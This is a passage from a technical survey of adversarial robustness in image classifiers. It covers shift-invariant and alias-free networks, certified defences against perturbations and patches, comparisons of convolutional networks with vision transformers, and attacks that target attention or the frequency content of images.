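*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) covers fractional shifts by treating the pixels as samples of a continuous image. A pixel grid can represent only waves up to a certain frequency, and any finer wave appears in the samples as a false coarse one, which is called aliasing. Striding causes aliasing unless a filter first removes the fine waves. ReLU also causes it, because its sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies. The paper replaces the activation function with a quadratic polynomial, which can at most double the highest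 frequency. The network applies the polynomial on a finer grid, filters out the new high frequencies and returns to the original grid. This makes the network exactly invariant to circular shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) adapts the method to XCiT, a transformer that computes its attention weights between channels instead of between patches. Each patch is represented by a list of numbers, and a channel is one entry of that list taken across all patches. XCiT multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products. Shifting the image, even by a fraction of a pixel, moves both channels together and leaves the sum unchanged. Standard attention lacks this property. Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual activation function, applied on a finer grid, because a polynomial reduced accuracy too much, so their network is only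 approximately invariant to shifts.

Both papers counted an ImageNet photograph as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every shift on a grid:

| Network | No shift | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel-grid shift | Training time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 82.12% | 76.63% | 73.65% | 84 |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.11% | 82.11% | 79.68% | 93 |
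| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% | 418 |
| XCiT-Small (transformer) | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 |
| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 |
| Alias-free XCiT-Small | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 |

The two halves of the table are not comparable, because the convolutional networks faced shifts of up to about 31 pixels and the transformers faced shifts of at most six. Within each half, the unmodified network loses between 5 and 11 points to an adversary who can only shift the image, and the alias-free version loses at most 0.7. The alias-free version takes five to seven times as long to train. On a third grid, with finer fractions of a pixel, APS did worse than no modification, keeping 76.31% accuracy while the unmodified ConvNeXt kept 77.82%.

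The proof for the alias-free ConvNeXt assumes circular shifts and ideal interpolation between pixels. When Michaeli and colleagues instead moved the cropping window over a larger photograph, which is closer to moving a camera, the alias-free network was still the most robust for shifts of two pixels or more. Its largest advantage over the unmodified network was 2.9 points. No architecture could guarantee the same answer under such shifts, since the object may leave the frame. The built-in symmetry mattered more on unusual inputs. On images with heavy noise, blur or similar corruption, fractional shifts reduced the other networks' remaining accuracy by up to 23% but did not reduce the alias-free network's accuracy.

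None of this protects against an adversary who edits pixels. More shift-invariant networks can be easier to fool with small pixel changes, and that finding is consistent with every figure in the table.

### Extending a certificate to whole orbits

Real inputs can change in both ways at once, such as when an image is rotated and noisy. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) asked what robustness should mean in that case. The usual definition requires the output to stay nearly constant when the input changes by at most ε, which can be unsuitable for two reasons. First, some outputs should change with the input. A network that predicts a vehicle's path from drone footage should rotate its prediction when the drone rotates. Second, two inputs can be far apart numerically while describing the same object.

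For example, a point cloud is a list of positions, and the order of the list carries no meaning. Listing the points (0, 0) and (3, 4) in the opposite order changes the coordinates by a Euclidean distance of √50, or about 7.1, although the object is the same. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore measure the distance after the best possible alignment:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, g·x′)

where g ranges over the group, here all reorderings. The reordered cloud is then at distance zero. They proved that this is the largest distance that treats all symmetric versions of x′ alike and never exceeds the original distance d.

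On the output side, they undo the transformation before comparing predictions. A prediction f(x) is robust if, for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and every g,

d_out( f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′) ) ≤ δ

If a classifier's task is invariant, g leaves the label unchanged and δ is zero, so the classifier must give the same label to every symmetric version of every slightly perturbed input.

Checking this condition directly can be intractable. For graphs, the aligned distance is the number of edges one must add or remove to turn one graph into another, ignoring node order, and deciding whether it is below a given limit is NP-hard. An equivariant model avoids this check. If f is equivariant, then f(g·x′) = g·f(x′), so g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = f(x′), and the condition reduces to ordinary robustness. Any standard certificate for an equivariant model therefore covers the whole orbit of every input within ε, provided the transformations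 preserve the distance d.

The symmetry enlarges the certified set to include the input's whole orbit, but it doesn't change ε, which has to be established by other means. If an ordinary certificate for the two-point cloud covers changes up to 0.1, the extended one also covers changes up to 0.1 to the reversed cloud.

Schuchardt and colleagues obtained their guarantee from randomized smoothing, which works with any architecture. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise around two nearby inputs overlaps heavily, so their vote shares can't differ by much, and a clear majority at one input implies the same majority nearby. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the vote shares are estimated from samples. Smoothing can destroy a model's symmetry, so they proved conditions under which the symmetry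 survives. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions meets these conditions for rotations, since rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged.

One experiment compared smoothed versions of two point-cloud classifiers, PointNet and DGCNN, which are both invariant to the order of the points. Both exceeded 80% accuracy on a set of 3D objects in 40 classes, but DGCNN had considerably higher certified accuracy. Their shared invariance evidently did not determine how large a perturbation they could withstand.

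In a second experiment, the model predicted the forces on atoms in molecules. These forces must rotate with the molecule. When atoms moved by up to 2 femtometres, the certified change in the forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's test error. An atom is roughly 100,000 femtometres across, so the guarantee covers tiny numerical errors. Schuchardt and colleagues say that malicious changes were not their main concern here.

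### Limiting the steepness of each layer

A network's structure can also provide ε if no layer can amplify a change in its input. This holds when each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that two inputs are never further apart after the layer than before it. ReLU meets this condition. A linear layer, including a convolution, meets it if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Designers can ensure this by dividing the matrix by its largest amplification factor or by using only matrices that preserve length. A stack of such layers also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

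The certificate then takes one line of arithmetic. Changing the input by δ moves the list of class scores by at most L‖δ‖, where L is the constant of the whole network. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times that amount. If the top class leads by a gap m, the answer cannot change unless

‖δ‖ ≥ m / (√2 · L)

If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the top class leads the runner-up by 0.5, no input change with an L2 norm below 0.35 can alter the prediction. Computing this bound takes a single forward pass and no sampling.

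Bounding an ordinary network in the same way usually gives a number too large to be useful, because multiplying the layers' constants ignores how the layers interact. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. Such gaps multiply over many layers. Training with the limit in place pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight.

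A network with a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 can't separate classes by amplifying small differences between inputs. If two images of different classes are 0.2 apart, their score lists can differ by at most 0.2, and multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help because L rises by the same factor. By the law of robustness, fitting noisy data this smoothly also takes far more parameters than fitting it without the constraint. Convolutions are easy to constrain this way, but standard attention has to be modified first.

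A small Lipschitz constant doesn't make a fragile classifier robust. The shift-invariant linear classifier on the 28-by-28 dot images has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when its weights have length 1. Its score on a white dot is 1/28, so its certificate correctly covers only changes shorter than 1/28.

### Certificates against patches

A patch adversary can replace every pixel inside one small square, such as a printed sticker, and put the square anywhere in the image. Because the new pixels can take any value, a bound on how steeply the network's output can change is of little use. Defences against patches instead limit how much of the network's evidence the square can affect.

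One way to get a guarantee from an architecture is to give each output a small receptive field, so that only a small region of the image can influence it. If a network classifies 17-by-17-pixel windows, spaced 8 pixels apart, on a 224-by-224 image and takes a vote, there are 676 votes. A 32-pixel-square patch (about 2% of the image) can overlap at most 36 of the windows. Switching all 36 votes to a rival class changes the lead by 72, so the prediction is certified against the patch whenever the correct class leads by more than 72 votes. With 97-pixel windows there would be only 256 votes, and a patch in the centre would overlap every window. The guarantee therefore depends on windows too small to contain most objects, and Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *CertMask* that this constraint can reduce clean accuracy.

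In a variant for vision transformers, the network sees only one strip or block of the image at a time, and each view supplies one vote. Attention works with any number of patches, so the transformer can leave out the hidden ones, whereas a convolutional network has to fill the gap with some value. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) class these methods as smoothing in *MRCert* and report that smoothing still reduces clean accuracy substantially on ImageNet.

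Masking defences avoid most of that loss by hiding only a small part of the image at a time. The best-known one is PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022). It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them fully covers any permitted patch. The guarantee applies to a clean image if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. The proof has three steps:

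1. Some mask M covers the adversary's patch. With M in place, the patched image and the clean image are identical, so the classifier gives the correct label whatever second mask it adds.
2. Suppose another mask leaves part of the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label. Adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label does not hold under every second mask.
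3. The defence looks for a first mask whose label holds under every second mask. M qualifies, and only the correct label can qualify.

Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. For another 21.8% of images, the answer is correct without a patch but isn't proven to stay correct with one. The main drawback is computation, since even 36 masks make 630 pairs.

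A weaker guarantee is that the system either answers correctly or raises a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences that offer this guarantee on ImageNet, all with the same patch size. Three earlier methods certified 64.9% of images with a vision transformer and 55.9% with a ResNet, a convolutional network. The paper's own method, HiCert, certified 70.1% with the transformer and 73.6% with the ResNet, so which architecture did better depended on the defence. Masking works with any classifier, and the architecture matters only through how well it classifies images with regions missing.

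These certificates also apply to clean images, which limits their use. A developer can establish that 62.1% of test images are safe, but someone who receives an image in deployment doesn't know whether it already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual masking certificate always fails on a successfully patched image. The certificate requires the masked and unmasked versions to get the same label, but covering the patch restores the original label. Their own method checks combinations of up to four masks and can certify such inputs, assuming that any input contains at most one patch. It certified 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, while PatchCURE, the leading earlier method, certified none.

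### When invariance is the error

Every guarantee so far assumes that the correct label stays the same over the protected set of inputs. If the label changes within that set, a network that gives the same answer throughout is wrong on some of those inputs. Rotation invariance suits a program that outlines cell nuclei, as Schuchardt and colleagues note, but not one that must tell a 6 from a 9. Control tasks can also break a built-in symmetry, for instance when gravity distinguishes up from down.

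The same can happen with limits on pixel changes. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and the adversary may move each by 0.5, any image can become a uniform grey. No classifier can then be certified as robust on both a 3 and a 7, because the same grey image lies in both permitted sets. Smaller changes may still alter the meaning of some images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) by making changes small enough that a model's answer provably stayed the same, but large enough that people gave the altered image a different label. Such images are called invariance-based adversarial examples, and defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse on them.

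Networks can also be invariant to far more than intended. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations.

In a G-CNN, one source of such excess is the pooling step that turns equivariant responses into an invariant output. Suppose a filter's responses in four orientations are (3, 1, 0, 0). Rotating the image cycles this list, and taking the maximum gives 3 each time. But (3, 0, 1, 0) also has a maximum of 3, and the same average, although no rotation turns one list into the other. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, proposed a layer that discards only the group action. For responses Θ it computes the triple correlation

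T(g₁, g₂) = Σ over g of Θ(g) · Θ(g g₁) · Θ(g g₂)

for all pairs g₁ and g₂. A transformation of the input only reorders the terms of the sum, so T is invariant. With g₁ as no turn and g₂ as a quarter turn, T is 9 for (3, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (3, 0, 1, 0). Products of two responses would not be enough, as they can't distinguish (3, 1, 0, 0) from its mirror image (3, 0, 0, 1), for which this entry of T is 3. Apart from degenerate cases in which some Fourier coefficient vanishes, two lists with the same triple correlation are always transformed copies of each other.

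To test this on trained networks, Sanborn and Miolane started from random images and optimised them to match a target digit's internal representation just before the final classifier. With the triple correlation, every image converged to the target or a transformed copy of it. With max pooling, they found unrelated images that matched the representation of each of 100 targets. The triple-correlation layer also improved accuracy over max pooling by 0.9 to 3.5 points in four tasks with rotated or reflected digits and 3D objects. For a group of |G| transformations, the layer needs |G|(|G| + 1)/2 outputs per filter, which is 36 for eight rotations and 1,176 for the 48 rotations and reflections of a cube.

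The dot images show how keeping more information can also help against ordinary attacks. If we treat the image as Θ and circular shifts as the group, the entry of T with both shifts zero is the sum of the cubed pixel values, which is positive for a white dot and negative for a black one. Darkening every pixel by 1/784 barely affects this sum, because the cubes of such small numbers are negligible. The shortest change that brings it to zero has length √½, or about 0.71, compared with 1/28 for mean brightness. The nearest-dot rule has the same distance of √½, and no classifier that labels all the dots correctly can do better.

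That calculation uses a rule chosen by hand, and Sanborn and Miolane did not test their trained networks against norm-bounded attacks. The classifier after the layer may still discard some of the information it receives. Because the layer's terms are cubic, doubling every response also multiplies the output by eight and its sensitivity to a given change by four. A complete invariant therefore removes one kind of adversarial example at the pooling step but may make the other kind easier to find.

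## Convolutional networks and vision transformers after ordinary training

Vision transformers began to match convolutional networks at classifying photographs in 2020, and within a year several groups reported that they were also harder to fool. The networks in these comparisons were trained ordinarily, without adversarial examples. But they often differed in size, training data and training method as well as architecture, and later studies tried to separate the effects of these differences.

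### The first comparisons

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked published ImageNet models under the max norm. The table gives accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in a standard image file.

| Network | How it combines image regions | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
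| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S/16 | Attention over all patches | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Dense layers over all patches | 73.8% | 41.9% | 34.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolution, with features borrowed from transformers | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolution | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Attention, after merging neighbouring patches | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
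| Swin-S/4 | Attention within small windows | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% |

PGD alone would have given a misleading ranking. Swin was 12 points ahead of the ResNet under PGD and 5 points behind it under AutoAttack. Attention doesn't explain which networks were more robust, since MLP-Mixer doesn't use it and did better than two of the three networks that do. The two most robust networks both let distant patches interact from the first layer, but six models with different training are too few to show that this made them more robust.

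The advantage also disappears quickly as the limit grows. At 0.003, still less than one brightness level, ViT-S/16 kept 6.0% accuracy and no convolutional network kept more than 0.6%. At 0.01, no model kept more than 0.1%.

Extra data probably does not explain the plain ViTs' advantage, although they were pre-trained on 14 million images and most of the convolutional networks had only the 1.3 million in the standard ImageNet training set. Two convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images kept only 6.5% and 8.1% under AutoAttack at 0.001. The training method had a much larger effect. ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% after its usual training and 59.8% when trained without extra data using sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

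Shao and colleagues also computed certificates with randomized smoothing, which a weak attack cannot inflate. They placed a denoising network in front of each classifier and certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for a ResNet-50 against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. But the ViT was also more accurate on denoised images, at 64.8% compared with 47.8%. Dividing the certified figures by these accuracies gives 61% for the ViT and 56% for the ResNet, a much smaller gap. Most of the certified gap therefore reflects a difference in average-case performance on noise.

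*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. With the smallest dataset, the ViTs did worse than ResNets of similar size on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. With the largest, they did better on most corruptions. Under PGD with changes of up to one brightness level, the ViTs did better even with the smallest dataset, so for models pre-trained on that dataset, the average-case ranking reversed under attack.

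The choice of attack could also reverse the ranking. With the medium-sized dataset, ResNets were more robust to the one-step FGSM attack and ViTs were more robust to PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step is better coordinated across the image in a ViT because the first layer processes each patch as a whole.

They also tested an adversary who can only shift the image by up to 16 pixels in each direction and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. Their search covered 2,511 combinations and didn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect the result. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy.

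*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) reported some of the largest advantages for transformers, but on images that no adversary had altered. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, a large ViT reached 28.1% accuracy, 4.3 times that of a comparable BiT, an enlarged ResNet with extensive pre-training. The dataset's creators call these photographs "natural adversarial examples", but nobody chose them to fool the ViT or the BiT, so they measure average-case performance. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that selecting the photographs with a ResNet-50 may also have made them especially hard for ResNets.

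### Matching size, data and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared networks of different sizes under different training. They compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data, and the networks reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy on clean images.

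Under AutoAttack with a limit of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. This gap of about 4 points is far smaller than the 35-point gap between the ViT and the ResNet in the table above. At the more usual limit of 4/255, both fell to zero. The two networks were still trained with different optimisers and data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and Bai and colleagues did not repeat this test with those matched, so it is unclear whether the 4-point gap came from the architecture.

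Bai and colleagues used adversarial training to compare the networks at 4/255, but they could not train both with the same recipe. The ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its strong augmentation, while the ResNet's recipe reduced DeiT-S's accuracy under PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%. Each network therefore kept most of its own recipe. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smooth activation function DeiT-S already used, closed the gap between them. It raised the ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.41% to 35.51%, compared with 35.50% for DeiT-S.

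Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is also part of an architecture. Their result shows that a convolutional network can reach this level of robustness without attention. Changing the activation function alone raised robust accuracy by 9 points, so the result doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.

Their patch test gives clearer evidence about ordinary training. The attack pastes four textured patches from a ready-made collection over up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with three kinds of augmentation that the ResNet had not, including CutMix, which replaces a rectangle of one training image with part of another. Adding CutMix alone raised the ResNet to 49.1%, all three together gave 48.6%, and the best combination gave 52.4%. The whole 28-point advantage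 came from the augmentation, which in effect gave DeiT-S practice with images containing foreign patches.

### The remaining advantage on shifted images

Matching the training did not remove the transformer's advantage on images from a different distribution than the training set. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and the ResNet-50 scored 3.2%, or 6.3% with the best training recipe that Bai and colleagues found for it. DeiT-S also did better on corrupted images and on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs but keeps their shapes.

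They attributed this advantage to the transformer's attention-based design after two further experiments. In the first, a ResNet-50 trained to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. DeiT-S scored 10.9% after being trained to imitate a ResNet-50 that scored 4.5%. In the second, a hybrid with transformer blocks on top of a small ResNet beat the ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. However, neither experiment separated attention from the other differences between transformers and ResNets.

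Two of the same researchers tested those other differences a year later and reached the opposite conclusion. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, changed ResNets in three ways without adding attention:

- The first layer cuts the image into separate 16-pixel patches, as a ViT does.
- Later filters are up to 11 pixels wide instead of three.
- Each block has one activation layer and one normalisation layer instead of three of each.

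All the models were trained with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe and used similar amounts of computation. The table shows the redesigned network that did best on most of the shifted test sets. Higher numbers are better except on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, where the score is an error rate relative to that of an older network.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Redesigned convolutional network |
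| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 9.9 | 16.2 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 51.2 | 42.8 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, embroidery and other renditions) | 39.2 | 41.9 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.7 | 29.1 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 7.0 | 19.9 | 12.5 |

The redesigned network beat DeiT-S on four of the five shifted sets. Splitting images into patches contributed much of the improvement. In one of the ResNets, changing only the first layer raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, but lowered it by 1.2 points on ordinary images. DeiT-S stayed ahead on ImageNet-A. Wang, Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the objects in those photographs are smaller, and larger input images did narrow the gap.

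Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected to matching the training. They thought Bai and colleagues' shortened recipe had held DeiT-S well below its best performance, which made the comparison less useful to someone choosing a model. They instead compared strong published models that were pre-trained on the same large dataset, each with its own design's recipe. ConvNeXt-XL, which is purely convolutional, had the highest accuracy on all four of their shifted test sets. It scored 61.1% on ImageNet-A, where the best transformer, Swin-L, scored 59.5%. On other measures, such as whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, neither family was consistently better.

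Their figures also weaken Paul and Chen's comparison. Using the same two designs, they measured ImageNet-A accuracy of 47.1% for the large ViT and 27.1% for the BiT. The ViT's accuracy was therefore 1.7 times the BiT's, instead of the 4.3 times in Paul and Chen's comparison. Such scores are sensitive to details unrelated to architecture. For the smallest BiT, preparing the input images differently raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 11.0% to 26.9%.

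In another experiment, Pinto and colleagues tested whether attention leads a network to use more of the available evidence. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either one alone could determine the label. After training, replacing the photograph with a random one barely affected most networks, while randomising the digit reduced the accuracy of all of them to roughly chance. The transformers relied on the digit, the easier cue, almost as completely as the convolutional networks did, even though attention gave every layer access to both halves of the image.

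The main experiments by Pinto and colleagues and by Wang, Bai and colleagues did not include an adversary, so closing the gap on shifted images is weak evidence about worst-case robustness. For example, a small ConvNeXt beat DeiT-S on corrupted images and renditions in Wang, Bai and colleagues' tests. But in Shao and colleagues' study, a somewhat larger ConvNeXt kept 15.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a version of DeiT-S that had learned partly from another network kept 43.1%. Neither of these last two models was pre-trained on extra data, but their training differed in other ways.

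### Patches that capture attention

Researchers developed PGD and AutoAttack mainly on convolutional networks, before vision transformers existed. A transformer could therefore look robust because these attacks exploit its particular weaknesses poorly. Attention is an obvious target because it lets one altered patch disturb all the others.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explained why ordinary gradient attacks miss this target. An adversary can change either the values that an attention layer averages or the weights it gives them. The softmax function makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the match score between query and key. Suppose 196 patches match a query equally well, so each has a weight of 0.5%. Raising one patch's score by 1 increases its weight to only 1.4%, but raising it by 10 increases the weight to 99%. The gradient reflects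 only the small initial effect, so an attack that follows it mostly changes the values instead. In trained ViTs, the part of the gradient that passes through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, maximises the match scores directly, before the softmax. The adversary knows the weights and can set the pixels in one fixed patch to any values, so the change is visible. A patch covering 0.5% of the image reduced ViT accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0%. The same approach nearly disabled DETR, a transformer that locates objects, by drawing its attention away from the rest of the scene.

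The architecture makes this attack possible, but training makes it much easier. In a simplified attention layer, the more the matrices that produce queries and keys amplified their input, the smaller the change the adversary needed. In the first layer of a ViT-B, the largest amplification factor of the combined query and key matrices was 0.8 with random weights and 61 after training. In DeiT-B, it reached 175.

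*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang et al., 2022) compared the two architectures under a similar threat model. Its attack finds the patch that receives the most attention from the others in the fifth layer, then optimises that patch's pixels both to cause a wrong answer and to attract more attention. DeiT-S was 18.7 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 under PGD, which could change every pixel by up to 0.001, but 16.3 points less accurate when the attacker could change one of 196 patches by any amount.

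However, this attack is better suited to the transformer than to the ResNet. The altered region coincides with one of DeiT-S's patches, and the attack uses attention to choose the region and to optimise it. For the ResNet, Fu and colleagues chose the region with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output. This was the strongest option they tried, but they did not develop an equally specialised attack on convolution. The ResNet's true accuracy against a single patch could therefore be well below the measured value. The ranking also depended on how many pixels in the patch the adversary could change and by how much.

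Gu, Tresp and Qin obtained related results in 2022 with a conventional patch attack. As Lovisotto and colleagues describe it, the patch drew the model's attention to itself without a special objective, and it also worked in other positions in the image. By contrast, the textured patches in Bai and colleagues' experiment did not target attention, and a ResNet with suitable augmentation scored within a few points of DeiT-S against them. Similar robustness to one patch attack doesn't imply similar robustness to others.

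### Which frequencies fool each network

Small convolutional filters favour fine detail in theory, and the perturbations that fool ViTs contain less of it, as Ortega Caro and colleagues found. Shao and colleagues measured how much this matters by computing ordinary PGD perturbations and then removing part of their frequency range. With a limit of 0.01, the remaining accuracy was:

| Part of the perturbation kept | ViT-B/16 | ResNet50-32x4d |
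| --- | --- | --- |
| Low frequencies | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| High frequencies | 33.4% | 3.3% |
| All frequencies | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The high frequencies alone defeated the ResNet but not the ViT. Both failed almost entirely against the complete perturbation. Placing ResNet layers in front of a ViT made it much more sensitive to high frequencies, lowering its accuracy from 33.4% to 7.3%, which supports the link between convolution and this sensitivity. The test is limited because it filters a finished perturbation, and an adversary restricted to low frequencies from the start could search for a more effective one.

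Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, optimised such changes directly. In an image's Fourier transform, the magnitude of each wave is its strength, and the phase determines where its light and dark bands fall. The paper compared white-box attacks that changed the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases, at equal mean squared change to the pixels.

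The pixel attack was the most effective against ResNets, and the phase attack was the most effective against ViTs and Swin. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed on most images, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to phase and magnitude changes. This pattern did not hold for very small changes, where some transformers were about as robust as ResNets to all the frequency attacks.

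The pixel attack can produce every image that the phase attack can, so an ideal pixel attack would be at least as successful for the same amount of change. Since the phase attack did better against ViTs, the pixel attack must have missed adversarial images within its reach. Part of the ViTs' apparent robustness to pixel changes was therefore due to an incomplete search, rather than to the architecture exchanging one weakness for another.

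The search also missed stronger attacks on ResNets. Restricting the phase attack to high frequencies made it more effective against a ResNet-50, even though the unrestricted version could have made the same changes.

Training also affected which attack worked best. The usual DeiT-S, which learns partly by imitating a convolutional network, was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, like a ResNet. When trained without that teacher, the same architecture was more vulnerable to the phase attack. Most of Kim and colleagues' transformers were pre-trained on more data than the ResNets, but a second comparison using only ImageNet-trained models gave similar results.

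A test without any attack supports the idea that transformers rely more on phase. Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. A ViT-B gave 33.9% of these mixtures the phase image's label, while a ResNet-50 did so for 2.0%. Neither network often chose the magnitude image's label.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports a similar division. Most of the harm comes from the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples in convolutional networks, and from the low and middle frequencies in ViTs. As more of an adversarial image's frequencies were restored, accuracy first rose because the added detail helped the network recognise the object, then fell as the harmful part of the perturbation returned.

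### Attacks that do not transfer

An adversary without access to a model's weights can attack a substitute model and use the resulting images, which may also fool the target. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this between ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on 300 million images, using PGD with changes of up to one brightness level. Perturbations made for a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.5 points, and those made for a ResNet lowered a ViT's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Using FGSM and larger changes, Shao and colleagues also found that adversarial images made for ViTs fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. In their tests, transfer worked best between similar designs.

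Researchers often use transfer attacks to check for gradient masking, because these attacks don't use the target's gradients. But a ViT may resist adversarial images made for a ResNet only because the two networks have different weaknesses. The test is more informative when the images are made for another ViT.

Because the two architectures have different weaknesses, combining them could also help with defence. Shao and colleagues and Paul and Chen both recount a 2021 finding by Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk that a combination of a transformer and convolutional networks resisted black-box attacks well. This benefit depends on the adversary not knowing the weights, since an adversary with access to the networks can optimise one perturbation against their combined loss. Even without access, attacks can transfer better than these early figures suggest. Lovisotto and colleagues report that later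 attacks designed for transformers produced images that fooled both other ViTs and convolutional networks more often.

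## Convolutional networks and vision transformers after adversarial training

After ordinary training, convolutional networks and vision transformers both lose nearly all their accuracy under attacks of the sizes researchers usually test, such as changes of up to 4/255 per pixel on ImageNet. Adversarial training makes both robust enough to compare under these attacks. But their robust accuracy also depends on the training method, the amount of data and the size of the network, any of which can matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

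### The size of each effect on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench makes these effects comparable because it tests every entry with AutoAttack at a max-norm limit of 8/255. Most entries are WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters in each layer. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. The table pairs entries that differ mainly in one respect.

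| Change | Network | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training instead of ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10, then 34-10 | 0.0% | 44.04% |
| A later training loss (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 53.08% |
| Extra training images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| More synthetic images and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16, then 94-16 | 70.69% | 73.71% |
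| Redesigned layers, with equally many synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16, then a modified version | 70.69% | 71.07% |

The redesign in the last row comes from *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which reports larger gains of 1 to 3 points in most of its CIFAR experiments. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) also raised the best result without extra data from 60.07% to 61.10%, with a network of 147 million weights instead of 267 million.

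The choice of design can matter much more than these refinements to an already good one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 28.02% for CeiT, a transformer with some convolution, to 45.81% for a ResNet. The ResNet was also 16 points more accurate on clean images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and transformers generally do poorly on such small datasets, so part of this gap is a difference in average-case performance.

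### How far scale can go

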